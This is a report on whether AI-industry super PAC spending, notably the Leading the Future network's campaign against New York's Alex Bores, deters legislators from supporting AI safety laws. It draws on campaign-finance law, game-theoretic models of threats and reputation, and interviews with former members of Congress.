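# Can campaign spending against pro-regulation candidates deter legislators from supporting AI safety laws?

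## The claim, the spending networks and the laws at stake

Leading the Future is a network of American political committees that investors and executives from the AI industry launched in August 2025. It started with about $100 million to support politicians who favour light regulation of AI and oppose those who want more. In November 2025 it named Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. He narrowly lost his primary in June 2026. Critics of the network had argued for months that it cared less about his seat than about deterring other legislators from sponsoring such laws.

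No industry can run a serious campaign against more than a few of the 535 members of Congress and some 7,400 state legislators. The critics' argument matters because, if the others watch those few campaigns and decide to leave AI alone, a fairly small amount of spending could settle whether AI safety laws pass anywhere in the country. In this report, an AI safety law is one that places duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. Deterrence, also called a chilling effect, means that legislators hold back from a position because they fear somebody will spend against them. Some people close to the fight believe the attack on Bores had the opposite effect, bringing his cause money and attention it would not otherwise have had.

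### Outside money and primaries

An individual may give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle, and corporations may not give to federal candidates at all. Neither restriction applies to independent expenditures, which are funds that a person or group spends to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any candidate's campaign.

Two court decisions in 2010 opened this route to companies and to pooled money. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not stop corporations and unions from making independent expenditures, reasoning that spending without a candidate's cooperation does not corrupt the candidate. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court reasoned that gifts to groups that only make such expenditures cannot corrupt candidates either, and it struck down the limits on those gifts.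 These rulings led to the creation of super PACs. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explains that these committees can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but cannot give them money or coordinate with them.

Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Many nonprofits that spend on politics, including 501(c)(4) organizations, do not have to, and they can give money to super PACs. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses the common term "dark money" for election spending by groups that do not disclose its sources. Both main AI networks include a nonprofit of this kind.

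Groups that want to punish a legislator usually do it in the primary, where each party picks its candidate. Most American districts lean so far towards one party that its primary in effect decides who wins the seat. New York's 12th district, where Bores ran, covers the middle of Manhattan and is safely Democratic. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that only about a fifth of eligible voters took part in the 2022 midterm primaries. Primary voters often know little about the candidates, and party labels don't help them choose because all the candidates belong to the same party. A few million dollars of advertising can therefore have much more influence than it would in the November general election, and even a legislator in a safe seat may have reason to fear a well-funded primary attack.

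### What the laws require

California and New York have the two best-known AI safety laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against employees who report safety concerns.

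Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025, which set the first fine at up to $10 million and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then pressed lawmakers to weaken the reporting duties and penalties, which brought the text closer to California's (CNBC, *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). Neither state's final law requires a company to ask permission before releasing a model.

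Federal preemption could undo both. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject, whether or not it sets a national standard of its own. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation but no federal safety rules. The Senate removed the moratorium, but Republican leaders still want preemption. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws is "going to be the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, told the network that members of both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing".

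Congress can preempt state AI laws, so a spending network that opposes those laws can try to scare state legislators away from writing them or members of Congress away from defending them. Targeting Congress would be more efficient if it worked, because one federal statute could override AI laws in all fifty states.

### The networks

Leading the Future is led by two political consultants, Josh Vlasto, who used to work for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and Zac Moffatt, who was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, lists the first backers: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. The network chose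 New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as its first four states.

In its launch statement, the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China to pull ahead in AI or slow the spread of AI's benefits. It also promised to oppose "those who support that agenda", which turned a lobbying position into a threat against people. Vlasto and Moffatt described their opponents as a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", and called their network the counterforce.

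The plan came from the cryptocurrency industry. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that spent heavily in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the Fairshake model as raising a massive amount of money, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry on regulation, and giving some to allies or possible allies in both parties.

A network that funds candidates in both parties needs separate committees, since few primary voters in either party would welcome a candidate backed by the other. Leading the Future works through Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It sent each of them $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Researcher Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed also lists Building the Future, which began running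 ads in favour of data centres in October 2026. The ads may have little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) compares a Think Big ad that praises a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" with another AI-funded ad that calls a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

It is hard to tell how much money the network has. It told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that its FEC filings for that year showed $50.8 million, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Unpaid pledges and money in a nonprofit that files no donor reports probably explain most of the gap. By the spring the announced total had passed $140 million, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash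 piles up* found that all $25 million of the main committee's first-quarter receipts came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. The announced figure may well matter more for deterrence than the one in its filings, because a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill reacts to what the network might spend. The network therefore has an incentive to make that amount sound large.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up the rival network, Public First, a few months after Leading the Future. At its centre is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which has ties to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. The nonprofit said at the end of June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers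 credited anger at the attacks on pro-regulation candidates, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Public First Action does not disclose its donors, according to CNBC, but the AI company Anthropic has made its own gifts public. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million to support public education about AI and to promote safeguards. The announcement did not mention any restriction on electoral use, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the gift as money to back candidates. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and stated that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Such a restriction has limited practical force, because a nonprofit with one donor covering its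 educational work can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million, according to Sledge. Leading the Future has emphasized the connection, and Vlasto told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds had set out to "spend millions to send Alex Bores to Congress".

Other companies have focused more on state politics. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, finances super PACs in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google both back another that works on California legislative races. State legislative campaigns are cheap, so a budget that would be small for a US Senate race can look overwhelming to a state legislator. Axios reported that Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by White House adviser David Sacks,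 planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support or oppose. Legislators can tell in advance from such a scorecard which votes will count against them.

Both main networks back some guardrails, CNBC notes, and they overlap on protecting children online. They differ most on whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. Vlasto wants a "broad, national, consistent framework", while Public First Action wants to preserve state authority. Its listed priorities also include legal protection for whistleblowers (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The two sides are closer on preemption than their advertising suggests, since Carson accepts that it would be natural if Congress passed comprehensive legislation. Leading the Future says it supports the RAISE Act as signed. It spent about $8 million against Bores, in large part because he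 had pushed for the stronger version, according to CNBC. A legislator might conclude from this that only modest AI bills are safe to support. That kind of deterrence would be easy to miss, because the legislator would still be voting for AI regulation.

### The claims of deterrence and backlash

White made the plainest case for deterrence in the NPR report that Michigan Public carried. She said one junior member of Congress would have little influence on national AI rules, so the spending has to serve some other purpose, and she thinks a major one is "sending a message to other candidates". Whichever network won, she said, would "use those victories as sort of a threat towards other candidates". If she is right, Leading the Future could deter legislators from supporting regulation, and Public First could deter them from opposing it.

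Leading the Future's own words give her some support. When it named Bores as its target, it also promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country", according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Politico that the network had looked able to "fundamentally reshape the incentives of politicians in Congress" when it entered the race. Calvin thinks the plan failed because so much money came in on Bores's side. Encode campaigns for AI regulation, so he has an interest in telling other politicians that the danger has passed.

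A week before his primary, Bores (2026) made both claims in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*. He wrote that Leading the Future's founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him. If they succeeded, he predicted, "a chilling effect will sweep into every statehouse and every congressional office". If he won, other politicians would learn that they could run on AI regulation and survive the spending. He also called the attack a "credential", which is the backlash claim that an attack helps its target because voters dislike the sponsor or because news of it brings donors and publicity. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued the day before the vote that this had already happened, and that Bores had gained support after being attacked.

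He then lost, and by his own account the chill should have followed. But his allies pointed to the narrow margin and the money they had raised, and Carson told Politico that the race was a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Whether the loss deterred other legislators has to be judged by what they did next, not by either man's interpretation of one result.

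### Deterrence and replacement

Campaign money can change policy without deterring any legislators if it helps elect people who already agree with the donor. This effect, replacement, is different from deterrence. The Campaign Legal Center describes both effects together, writing that super PAC money can decide who wins a close race and whether the winner supports a bill that the donors oppose. They need separate treatment here because deterrence concerns only legislators who hold office and could have acted otherwise.

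If attack campaigns have much effect on AI legislation, most of it would have to come from deterring legislators who aren't attacked, because the money covers few races. Leading the Future pledged at least $10 million against Bores. At that price, the $140 million it had announced by spring 2026 would pay for 14 such campaigns, with nothing left to support allies. Fourteen seats could tip a closely divided chamber, but they are a very small share of the seats in all the legislatures that might take up an AI bill.

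To show replacement, a researcher has to establish that the money changed who won and that the winner acts differently from how the loser would have. The winner in Manhattan, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so on the issue that provoked the attack, the district may have replaced one supporter of regulation with another.

Evidence of deterrence would be a difference in behavior between legislators whom the spending could hurt and those whom it could not. Suppose two members of a state assembly hold the same views on AI, but one faces a primary next year and the other is retiring. If the first removes her name from an AI bill after a $10 million threat and the second leaves his on, fear of the spending is a likely cause. Real evidence is seldom so clean, but the same comparison can work at a larger scale, using both groups' sponsorships, amendments and votes before and after a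 threat. A general decline in support for AI bills would be much weaker evidence, since lobbying, instructions from party leaders or an honest change of mind could also cause it. Even the softening of the RAISE Act, which came within weeks of the threat against its sponsor, could reflect the governor's own preference.

The hardest cases to study are those that don't appear in the voting record. Roll-call votes, which record each legislator's choice, cover only bills that reach the floor. A legislator who decides not to write a bill casts no vote on it and may never tell anyone why. The threat is often implicit, because she has seen what happened to Bores and infers that she could face the same spending. Researchers can learn about some of these decisions through interviews, although politicians have good reasons to deny that money influences them.

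Backlash needs its own test because the same attack can cause both backlash and deterrence. Evidence of backlash would include votes or donations that an attacked candidate gained because of the attack, and legislators who took up AI bills after it when they otherwise would not have. An attack might make its target famous and double his fundraising while his colleagues, who do not want to face a year of the same advertising, find another issue to work on.

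## How a threat to spend could change votes: the formal models

If a legislator sees a group attack a colleague and then picks another issue, the group gets what it wanted without spending anything against her. Economists have used this idea to explain the old puzzle of why American interest groups spend so little on politics compared with what government policy is worth to them.

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why interest groups give so little to politicians when policy is worth so much to them. The sugar industry is an example. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) cites an official estimate that federal sugar protection was worth over $1 billion to American producers in 1998. The industry contributed $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle, or about 0.15% of what it gained in the same period. If political giving really brought returns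 that large, other industries should have been giving heavily too. But *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that 40% of Fortune 500 companies did not even have a political action committee (PAC), which can give limited sums directly to candidates. Only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit. The paper concludes that most political giving is consumption, done for its own sake, and that it buys little policy.

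Chamon and Kaplan instead argue that a group able to fund a candidate's opponent may win her support without paying either of them, so recorded contributions could reflect only a small part of the group's influence. If they are right, Leading the Future's total spending would be a poor measure of how many legislators it deterred.

### How a threat can replace a gift

Chamon and Kaplan's model has three players: candidates A and B, who compete for one seat, and a special interest group. The group cares about one policy and its own money, and does not mind which candidate wins. The candidates care only about winning. The group moves first, telling both candidates how much it will give each of them for every combination of positions they might take. The candidates then simultaneously decide how far to support the group's policy, and the group pays out as promised. In most earlier models, what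 a group gave a candidate depended only on her own position, but here A's position can also change what B receives.

The median voter, who stands in the middle of the range of opinion, decides the election. She votes for A when

b + ε + W(τA) − W(τB) + mA − mB > 0

The first term, b, is the electorate's average leaning towards A on matters the candidates cannot change, such as their ideology. ε is a random swing in opinion that averages zero. τA and τB are how much A and B support the group's policy, and W(τ) is the effect of that policy on the voter's satisfaction. W is zero when a candidate offers the group nothing and falls as τ rises, because voters dislike the policy. mA and mB are the campaign funds the two candidates spend, in the same units as the voter's satisfaction. A therefore loses votes by supporting the group's policy and by letting B become better funded.

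Suppose the race is close and the group can give at most M to one candidate. If A refuses to support the group's policy, the group gives M to B, and the left-hand side of the condition falls by M. If A gives in, it falls by as much as voters dislike her concession. She does better to give in as long as that fall is smaller than M, so the group can demand concessions up to the point where W(τA) = −M. It can do the same to B. Both candidates then support the policy, the group pays nobody, and each candidate has the same chance of winning as before, because their losses with voters cancel out. They would have done just as well if both had refused, but neither can risk refusing alone.

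When one candidate is well ahead, the group gains more by paying her as well as threatening her, since she will probably be the one making policy. In Chamon and Kaplan's example, the group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she withholds her support. If she refuses, she loses the $2,000 and her opponent gets $10,000, so she offers as much support as a plain gift of $12,000 would have bought. The weaker candidate's rival gets $2,000 from the group if he cooperates and $10,000 if he refuses, so he offers support worth the $8,000 difference. In total, the group spends $2,000 and receives support worth $20,000.

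A group can also use the same reserve to threaten many legislators at once. Eleven sugar PACs ended the 1998 cycle with at least $10,000 each, the most a PAC could give one candidate. If all eleven had threatened every winner of a House seat, each winner would have faced the prospect of $110,000 going to her opponent. Over 435 seats, the threats would have totaled $48 million, 40 times what the sugar PACs actually gave in House races. But the industry's PACs had only about $800,000 in reserve between them, enough to carry out the threat in seven districts, so the strategy depends on legislators not defying it together.

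No limit like M applies to super PACs. Chamon and Kaplan argue that the 2010 court rulings must therefore have increased interest groups' influence, although the largest groups might spend less, because the threat of unlimited spending may be enough on its own.

### The evidence from House races

Chamon and Kaplan tested the model on PAC contributions in the House elections of 1984 to 1990. They counted a PAC as a special interest if it gave each major party between 25% and 75% of its money, and treated more partisan PACs as groups that care who wins. Under the model, a special interest should never fund both candidates in a race, because it could cut both contributions by the same amount without losing any support.

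The data fit this prediction well. Even in races where the winner took 51% of the vote or less, gifts that cancelled each other out made up only 7.4% of special-interest money, while standard models imply a share near 100%.

Chamon and Kaplan also predicted that special interests would favor safe winners, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Candidates who won with over 60% of the vote received about $182,000 each from special-interest PACs, in 2010 dollars, compared with $133,000 for candidates in close races. Partisan PACs gave more to candidates in close races ($161,000) than to safe winners ($112,000). But the close-race averages include losers. Counted by race, special interests put more into close contests ($266,000) than into lopsided ones ($185,000), which doesn't fit well with a model where the group can stop paying once a race is close enough. Chamon and Kaplan explain this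 by assuming that the groups care far more about their policy than voters do, so very few races are close enough for the groups to stop paying.

A bigger problem is that the data cover payments, not threats. A PAC that gave to likely winners only to gain access to them would produce much the same pattern. Chamon and Kaplan have only anecdotes about threats. For example, the tobacco industry's PACs split their contributions evenly between the parties in 1990 but gave 79% to Republicans in 1998, after Democrats had supported laws and lawsuits against tobacco companies. Chamon and Kaplan also excluded independent expenditures, which were small at the time, and did not model primaries, whereas the attack on Alex Bores was an independent expenditure in a primary.

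The model cannot produce such an attack either. Everyone knows what everyone else will do, so the candidates always comply and the group never has to carry out its threat.

### Influence without a bargain

Chamon and Kaplan assume that candidates believe the group's announcement, but it isn't obvious why they should. Once a legislator has voted, punishing her costs money and does not change the vote. An open offer of money for votes would also look a lot like bribery.

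*Influence without Bribes* (Fox and Rothenberg 2011) models influence without a bargain or an explicit threat. An incumbent chooses between policy x, which the group wants, and policy y. The group does not know which she prefers, so it draws conclusions from her choice and then gives to whichever candidate seems more likely to choose x after the election. An incumbent who chooses y looks like a probable opponent, which gives the group a reason to fund her challenger, and she can foresee this. The implicit threat is credible because funding the challenger would serve the group's own interests.

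How far does this bend her behavior? Let t be the value she puts on x over y, which is negative if she prefers y. Let ρ be the value of holding office, Δ the amount by which choosing x improves her chance of re-election once the group has responded, and π the chance that her challenger favors x. Fox and Rothenberg's *On-line Appendix for "Influence without Bribes"* (2011) contains the proof that she chooses x whenever t is greater than

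−ρΔ / (1 − πΔ)

Suppose a legislator values her seat at 100, choosing x raises her chance of keeping it by one percentage point, and the challenger is as likely to favor x as not. The threshold is then about −1.005, so she will vote against her own view if following it is worth less to her than about 1% of the value of her seat.

Fox and Rothenberg prove that a group can influence an incumbent's vote without giving her any money. They also show that this effect can vanish if the group already knows what she thinks, because it then learns nothing new from her vote and has no reason to change its spending in response. A campaign like Leading the Future's may therefore deter some legislators more than others. Bores wrote an AI safety law and ran for Congress on it, so one cautious vote would not have persuaded anybody that he had changed his mind. Most legislators have no record on AI, so they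 have much more to gain from caution.

### A decision rule

When Δ is small, the bottom of that fraction is close to 1. Leaving it out gives a simple rule, in which a legislator backs a bill if

B > q × d × V

B is what backing the bill is worth to a legislator, including her belief in it and any credit she gets with voters and donors. The added chance that a group will target her for backing it is q, and d is the fall in her chance of winning if it does. V is what the seat is worth to her. If V is 100, B is a percentage of that value.

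The group's budget limits q. The attack on Bores cost about $8 million. At that price, Leading the Future's initial $100 million would pay for 12 attacks. If the group chose its 12 targets at random from all members of Congress and the state legislatures, each legislator would have about a 0.15% chance of being attacked.

The network would not choose its targets at random. If 200 legislators were known for backing AI safety laws, their average risk of being attacked would be about 6%. If there were only 12, the network could attack all of them. So the risk, q, falls as more legislators back these laws, and the first sponsor faces the greatest risk. Legislators who like a bill therefore have a reason to wait for others to go first, and if they all wait, nobody sponsors it.

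The values in this table are illustrative, and none of them is an estimate.

| Case | q | d | q × d × V, with V = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 200 known backers, who judges a small risk accurately | 6% | 5 points | 0.3 |
| The same backer, if she exaggerates the risk | 50% | 30 points | 15 |
| A legislator whom the group has already named as its target | 100% | 5 points | 5 |

Suppose backing the bill is worth 2% as much to a legislator as keeping her seat. She backs it if she judges the risk accurately but drops it if she exaggerates the risk, even though the network's budget is the same in both cases. If the bill is worth only 0.1% as much as her seat, she drops it even when she judges the risk accurately. I expect many possible co-sponsors to be in this position, because they could put the same effort into another bill that nobody is threatening them over.

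Suppose, again only for illustration, that d rises in proportion to spending, so that a candidate loses 5 points to an $8 million attack and about 0.6 to a $1 million one. Then q × d doesn't depend on how a group divides its money. With $96 million, a network could make 12 large attacks or 96 small ones on the 200 backers. The small attacks are eight times as likely to reach any one legislator and do an eighth of the damage. Michigan Public reported in June 2026 that Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races, which averages less than $1 million a race, and some of that money supported allies. Sums that small have more effect in state races. If $500,000 were enough to dominate one, $100 million would cover 200.

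A perfectly informed legislator would therefore have no special reason to fear one huge attack. Less informed legislators might, because a huge attack is hard to miss. In *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), Adam Billen of Encode AI says the first advertisement against Bores showed that regulating AI turns the network against a politician, and the second showed how dangerous that is. In terms of the rule, the first raises other legislators' estimates of q and the second their estimates of d. Billen thinks the aim was to "scare other legislators into submission", though he is guessing at his opponents' motives.

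### Why a group might overspend on an early target

Economists have studied a similar problem in which a chain has stores in many towns, and a rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Sharing is the better choice in any single town, but it seems natural for the chain to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

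The economist Reinhard Selten showed that this does not follow if everyone is rational and fully informed. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to scare off, so it will share the market. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the second-to-last town would scare nobody either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights and every rival opens.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that this result is overturned if rivals see even a very small chance that the chain likes price wars. If the chain shares a market even once, rivals learn that it is an ordinary chain, and all the later ones open. An ordinary chain therefore fights early on to keep them unsure. With n towns left, a rival stays out if the probability that the chain likes fighting is greater than bⁿ, where b is what the rival would earn by opening unopposed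 and 1 − b is what it would lose in a price war. If b is one half and ten towns are left, bⁿ is 1 in 1,024, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 is enough to keep the rival out.

In politics, the super PAC is like the chain store, and a legislator who sponsors a bill is like someone opening a competing shop. Eight million dollars is a lot to spend on influencing one House seat, but if the attack also persuaded 100 other legislators not to support AI regulation, it would have cost $80,000 for each of them.

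In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar result with a somewhat different model. They point out that an attack works if it leaves the rival worse off than if the rival had put its money elsewhere, even if the rival stays in business. By this standard, whether Bores won or lost matters less than whether other legislators who watched his campaign would want to go through the same thing.

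Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is more valuable the more often its owner can use it. A network that hopes to influence thousands of legislators over many years can justify spending more on its first target than one concerned with a single vote. Once it has the reputation, it seldom has to fight, because only the toughest opponents still challenge it. The legislators a group attacks are therefore likely to be the hardest to scare, so studying them alone would make deterrence look weaker than it is.

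Unlike the chain, which can afford to fight every rival and faces them one at a time, a super PAC has a limited budget and faces legislators who can act together. If 50 of them sponsor a bill on the same day and the super PAC attacks 12, the other 38 show their colleagues that most sponsors are not attacked.

### Where the threat fails

Public concern about an issue reduces a group's influence without eliminating it. In Chamon and Kaplan's condition, a candidate loses votes by supporting a policy the public dislikes. If voters' dislike grows in proportion to the policy, and they come to dislike any given policy twice as much, the same threat wins half as large a concession. In Fox and Rothenberg's model, voters punish incumbents who seem to share the group's views. Without donations, some incumbents who agree with the group vote against it to please the public. Allowing donations leads some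 of them to vote with the group instead.

This protection works only if voters know the fight is about AI. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post by one of his supporters on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the network's attack ads do not mention AI safety because the network's position is unpopular. Advertising on other subjects keeps voters from learning that AI is the issue, while legislators, who follow political news, still know why the money was spent.

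Counter-spending can cancel the threat, since only the difference between mA and mB affects the median voter. Using data on congressional elections from 2010 to 2020, *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on U.S. Elections* (2026) found that super PAC spending by each side prompts offsetting responses. According to Encode AI, super PACs that favor regulation spent over $18 million on ads for Bores, more than offsetting the $8 million on the other side.

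Other legislators will care whether anyone would defend them too. Like a fund that threatens attacks, a defensive fund has to spend money only where an attack takes place, so enough money for a dozen campaigns could reassure hundreds of legislators if they trust it. But it won't reassure those who expect it to rescue only a few favorites.

Ansolabehere and colleagues objected to models in which donors buy a lot of influence with little money. If influence were that cheap, they argued, more donors would enter the market. In AI politics, a rival did start counter-spending within a few months. In a version of Kreps and Wilson's model where neither side knows how tough the other is, each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, and both may lose money for a long time.

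Backlash makes d negative. If an attack would raise a legislator's chance of winning by 3 points, and q is 6%, the right-hand side of the rule becomes −0.18. She would then support even a bill she slightly dislikes, and a greater risk of attack would make her more willing to support it. But d can vary between candidates. A well-known candidate in Manhattan with donors across the country might benefit from an attack that would end the career of an obscure state assembly member.

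The rule also leaves out the harm an attack does to a politician apart from lost votes, such as months of extra fundraising and hostile ads that her family will see. Because of this harm, an attack can deter other legislators even if it takes no votes from its target. If h is the size of the harm, the rule becomes B > q × (d × V + h). For example, a politician might expect an attack to have no effect on her chance of winning, so d is zero, but be willing to give up 5% of the value of her seat to avoid it. If q is 6%, backing the bill must again be worth more than 0.3 to her, as in the first case in the table.

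## What politicians say about threats of outside spending

The decision rule above depends on how likely legislators think an attack is and how much they think it would hurt them. When a legislator gives in to a threat, the group behind it has no reason to attack her and so no spending to report. Campaign finance filings can't show what legislators believe about either question, so the simplest way to find out is to ask them.

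For *The New Soft Money* (2014), Tokaji and Strause interviewed politicians and campaign staff about the 2012 congressional elections, the first full election cycle after the court rulings that led to super PACs. Tokaji was a law professor at Ohio State University and Strause a research fellow there. They identified about 300 candidates and senior campaign staff from the 13 Senate races and 33 House races with the most independent spending. They also wrote to other members of Congress who had recently lost or retired, and to almost three dozen groups that had spent money on the elections.

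Tokaji and Strause approached nearly 400 people. Of these, 28 spoke on background, so the study does not name them, and 15 spoke on the record. Most of the 15 were former members of Congress. They also approached dozens of sitting members, but none would speak on the record.

### Threats that nobody has to state

Only two interviewees described a direct threat. A congressional aide said a lobbyist had warned that his client would spend money against the aide's boss if the boss took a particular action. The boss ignored the threat, and the lobbyist was rebuked. Ben Nelson, a former Democratic senator from Nebraska, said a caller had promised to spend heavily to defeat him if he voted a certain way. He voted as he had planned to, and said this had happened only once in 20 years. Staff of outside groups said they had never made such a threat and knew of no colleague who had.

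Interviews with politicians can't show that direct threats don't work. A politician who refused a threat looks good telling the story, but one who gave in would have to admit to something close to selling a vote. Even if half of all direct threats succeeded, interviews would probably turn up only the failures.

Most of the former members thought direct threats were unnecessary. Bob Kerrey, another former Nebraska senator, who ran for the Senate again in 2012 and lost, described a senator who decides, after looking at the evidence, to act on climate change. That senator knows that if he does, the Koch brothers, two wealthy conservative donors, will pay for ads against him in a primary. "They don't have to threaten me," Kerrey said. "I just know they're going to do it."

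Kerrey added that such a senator might persuade himself that he had agreed with the donors all along. He could then honestly tell an interviewer that no threat had ever changed his mind. A former Senate aide said the chance of outside spending might affect "what you decide to take to the Senator" and how staff present it. This effect is even harder to detect, because if an aide drops an idea for this reason, the senator may never hear of it.

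Tim Holden, a Pennsylvania Democrat who lost his primary in 2012, said any member of Congress is now "scared to death that they might get hit from the outside". When he felt an attack coming, he asked the coal industry for help. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor whom Tokaji and Strause quote, told a Senate subcommittee that incumbents look for "Super PAC insurance", a promise that a friendly super PAC will defend them if a hostile one attacks. He credited the idea to the former senator Evan Bayh. Such counter-spending can protect a legislator, but it gives her a reason to please the group that defends her.

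Others thought money had less power. Nelson doubted that many politicians, if any, let money overrule their judgment, and he did not think outside spending affected which bills Congress took up. Joe Walsh, an Illinois Republican who lost his seat in 2012, said members talked much more about their worry of getting a challenger than about money, although they assumed that money would come with the challenger. He also said that outside groups and PACs very rarely change what a member thinks, but that PACs, which can meet and plan with members, influence which issues members push.

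Groups that had spent to help candidates were often disappointed. One had hoped its spending would "pave the way for policy conversations after the elections", but did not get the legislation it wanted. Tokaji and Strause suggested that groups may gain more influence by attacking opponents than by helping friends. Two years later, in *How Sausage Is Made* (2016), they compared the large donations that parties could accept before 2002 to a hundred-dollar bill slipped to a nightclub bouncer, and independent spending to "a menacing bulge in one's jacket pocket".

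### Scorecards and the Plan B vote

An implicit threat works best if legislators know exactly what would trigger it, and many groups tell them with a scorecard. The group chooses a set of votes, often emails legislators beforehand that a vote will count, and publishes a score showing how often each legislator sided with the group. Innovation Council Action's planned scorecard on President Trump's AI agenda would work similarly.

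Scorecards are an old and mostly harmless practice. Mark Critz, a former Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania, said an alert from a group he usually agreed with could help him when he didn't know the details of a bill. But members also connect the scores with campaign spending. Walsh said members assumed that money would be "a byproduct of whatever that number was". An employee of one outside group told Tokaji and Strause that the group "recognizes who's studying for the test".

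Steve LaTourette, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, thought the scorecard made an explicit threat unnecessary. He gave an example from December 2012, when large tax increases and spending cuts were about to take effect. John Boehner, the Republican speaker of the House, proposed a compromise known as Plan B, which let tax rates rise for people making over $1 million. LaTourette was at the meeting where House Republicans discussed it. He said members whispered that the Club for Growth and FreedomWorks, two conservative groups, and perhaps a third, Heritage Action, had sent an alert that supporting Plan B would hurt a member's score. He saw the mood change as "48 of them or whatever it was" decided they couldn't support it. The plan failed because Boehner could not find enough votes.

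The members and the bill were the same before and after the alert, so the alert probably caused at least some of the change. It is less clear that fear of spending was the reason. Many Republicans already disliked raising taxes, and an alert from groups they trusted may have convinced them that Plan B was a bad bill. LaTourette described the pressure as a "double whammy", in which the groups would first email their supporters in a member's district and then spend money if the member had a primary opponent. He also had a stake in the argument, because by the time of the interview he ran an outside spending group, the Main Street Partnership.

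### How a few examples make a threat credible

The reputation models suggest that a group can frighten many legislators by attacking a few, and Tokaji and Strause found some support for this. Members judged a group by what it had done in other people's races, and a few examples seemed to be enough. An employee of one group said, "even when we lose, we win", and one of the two main examples was Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator who had won his primary. The other, Republican senator Richard Lugar, had lost his in 2012.

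For example, Tokaji and Strause tell a story about Ralph Hall, a Republican congressman who had won a contested primary in 2012 and faced another hard race in 2014. Hall sent an outside group an autographed photograph of himself with a note saying he was on its side on a particular issue.

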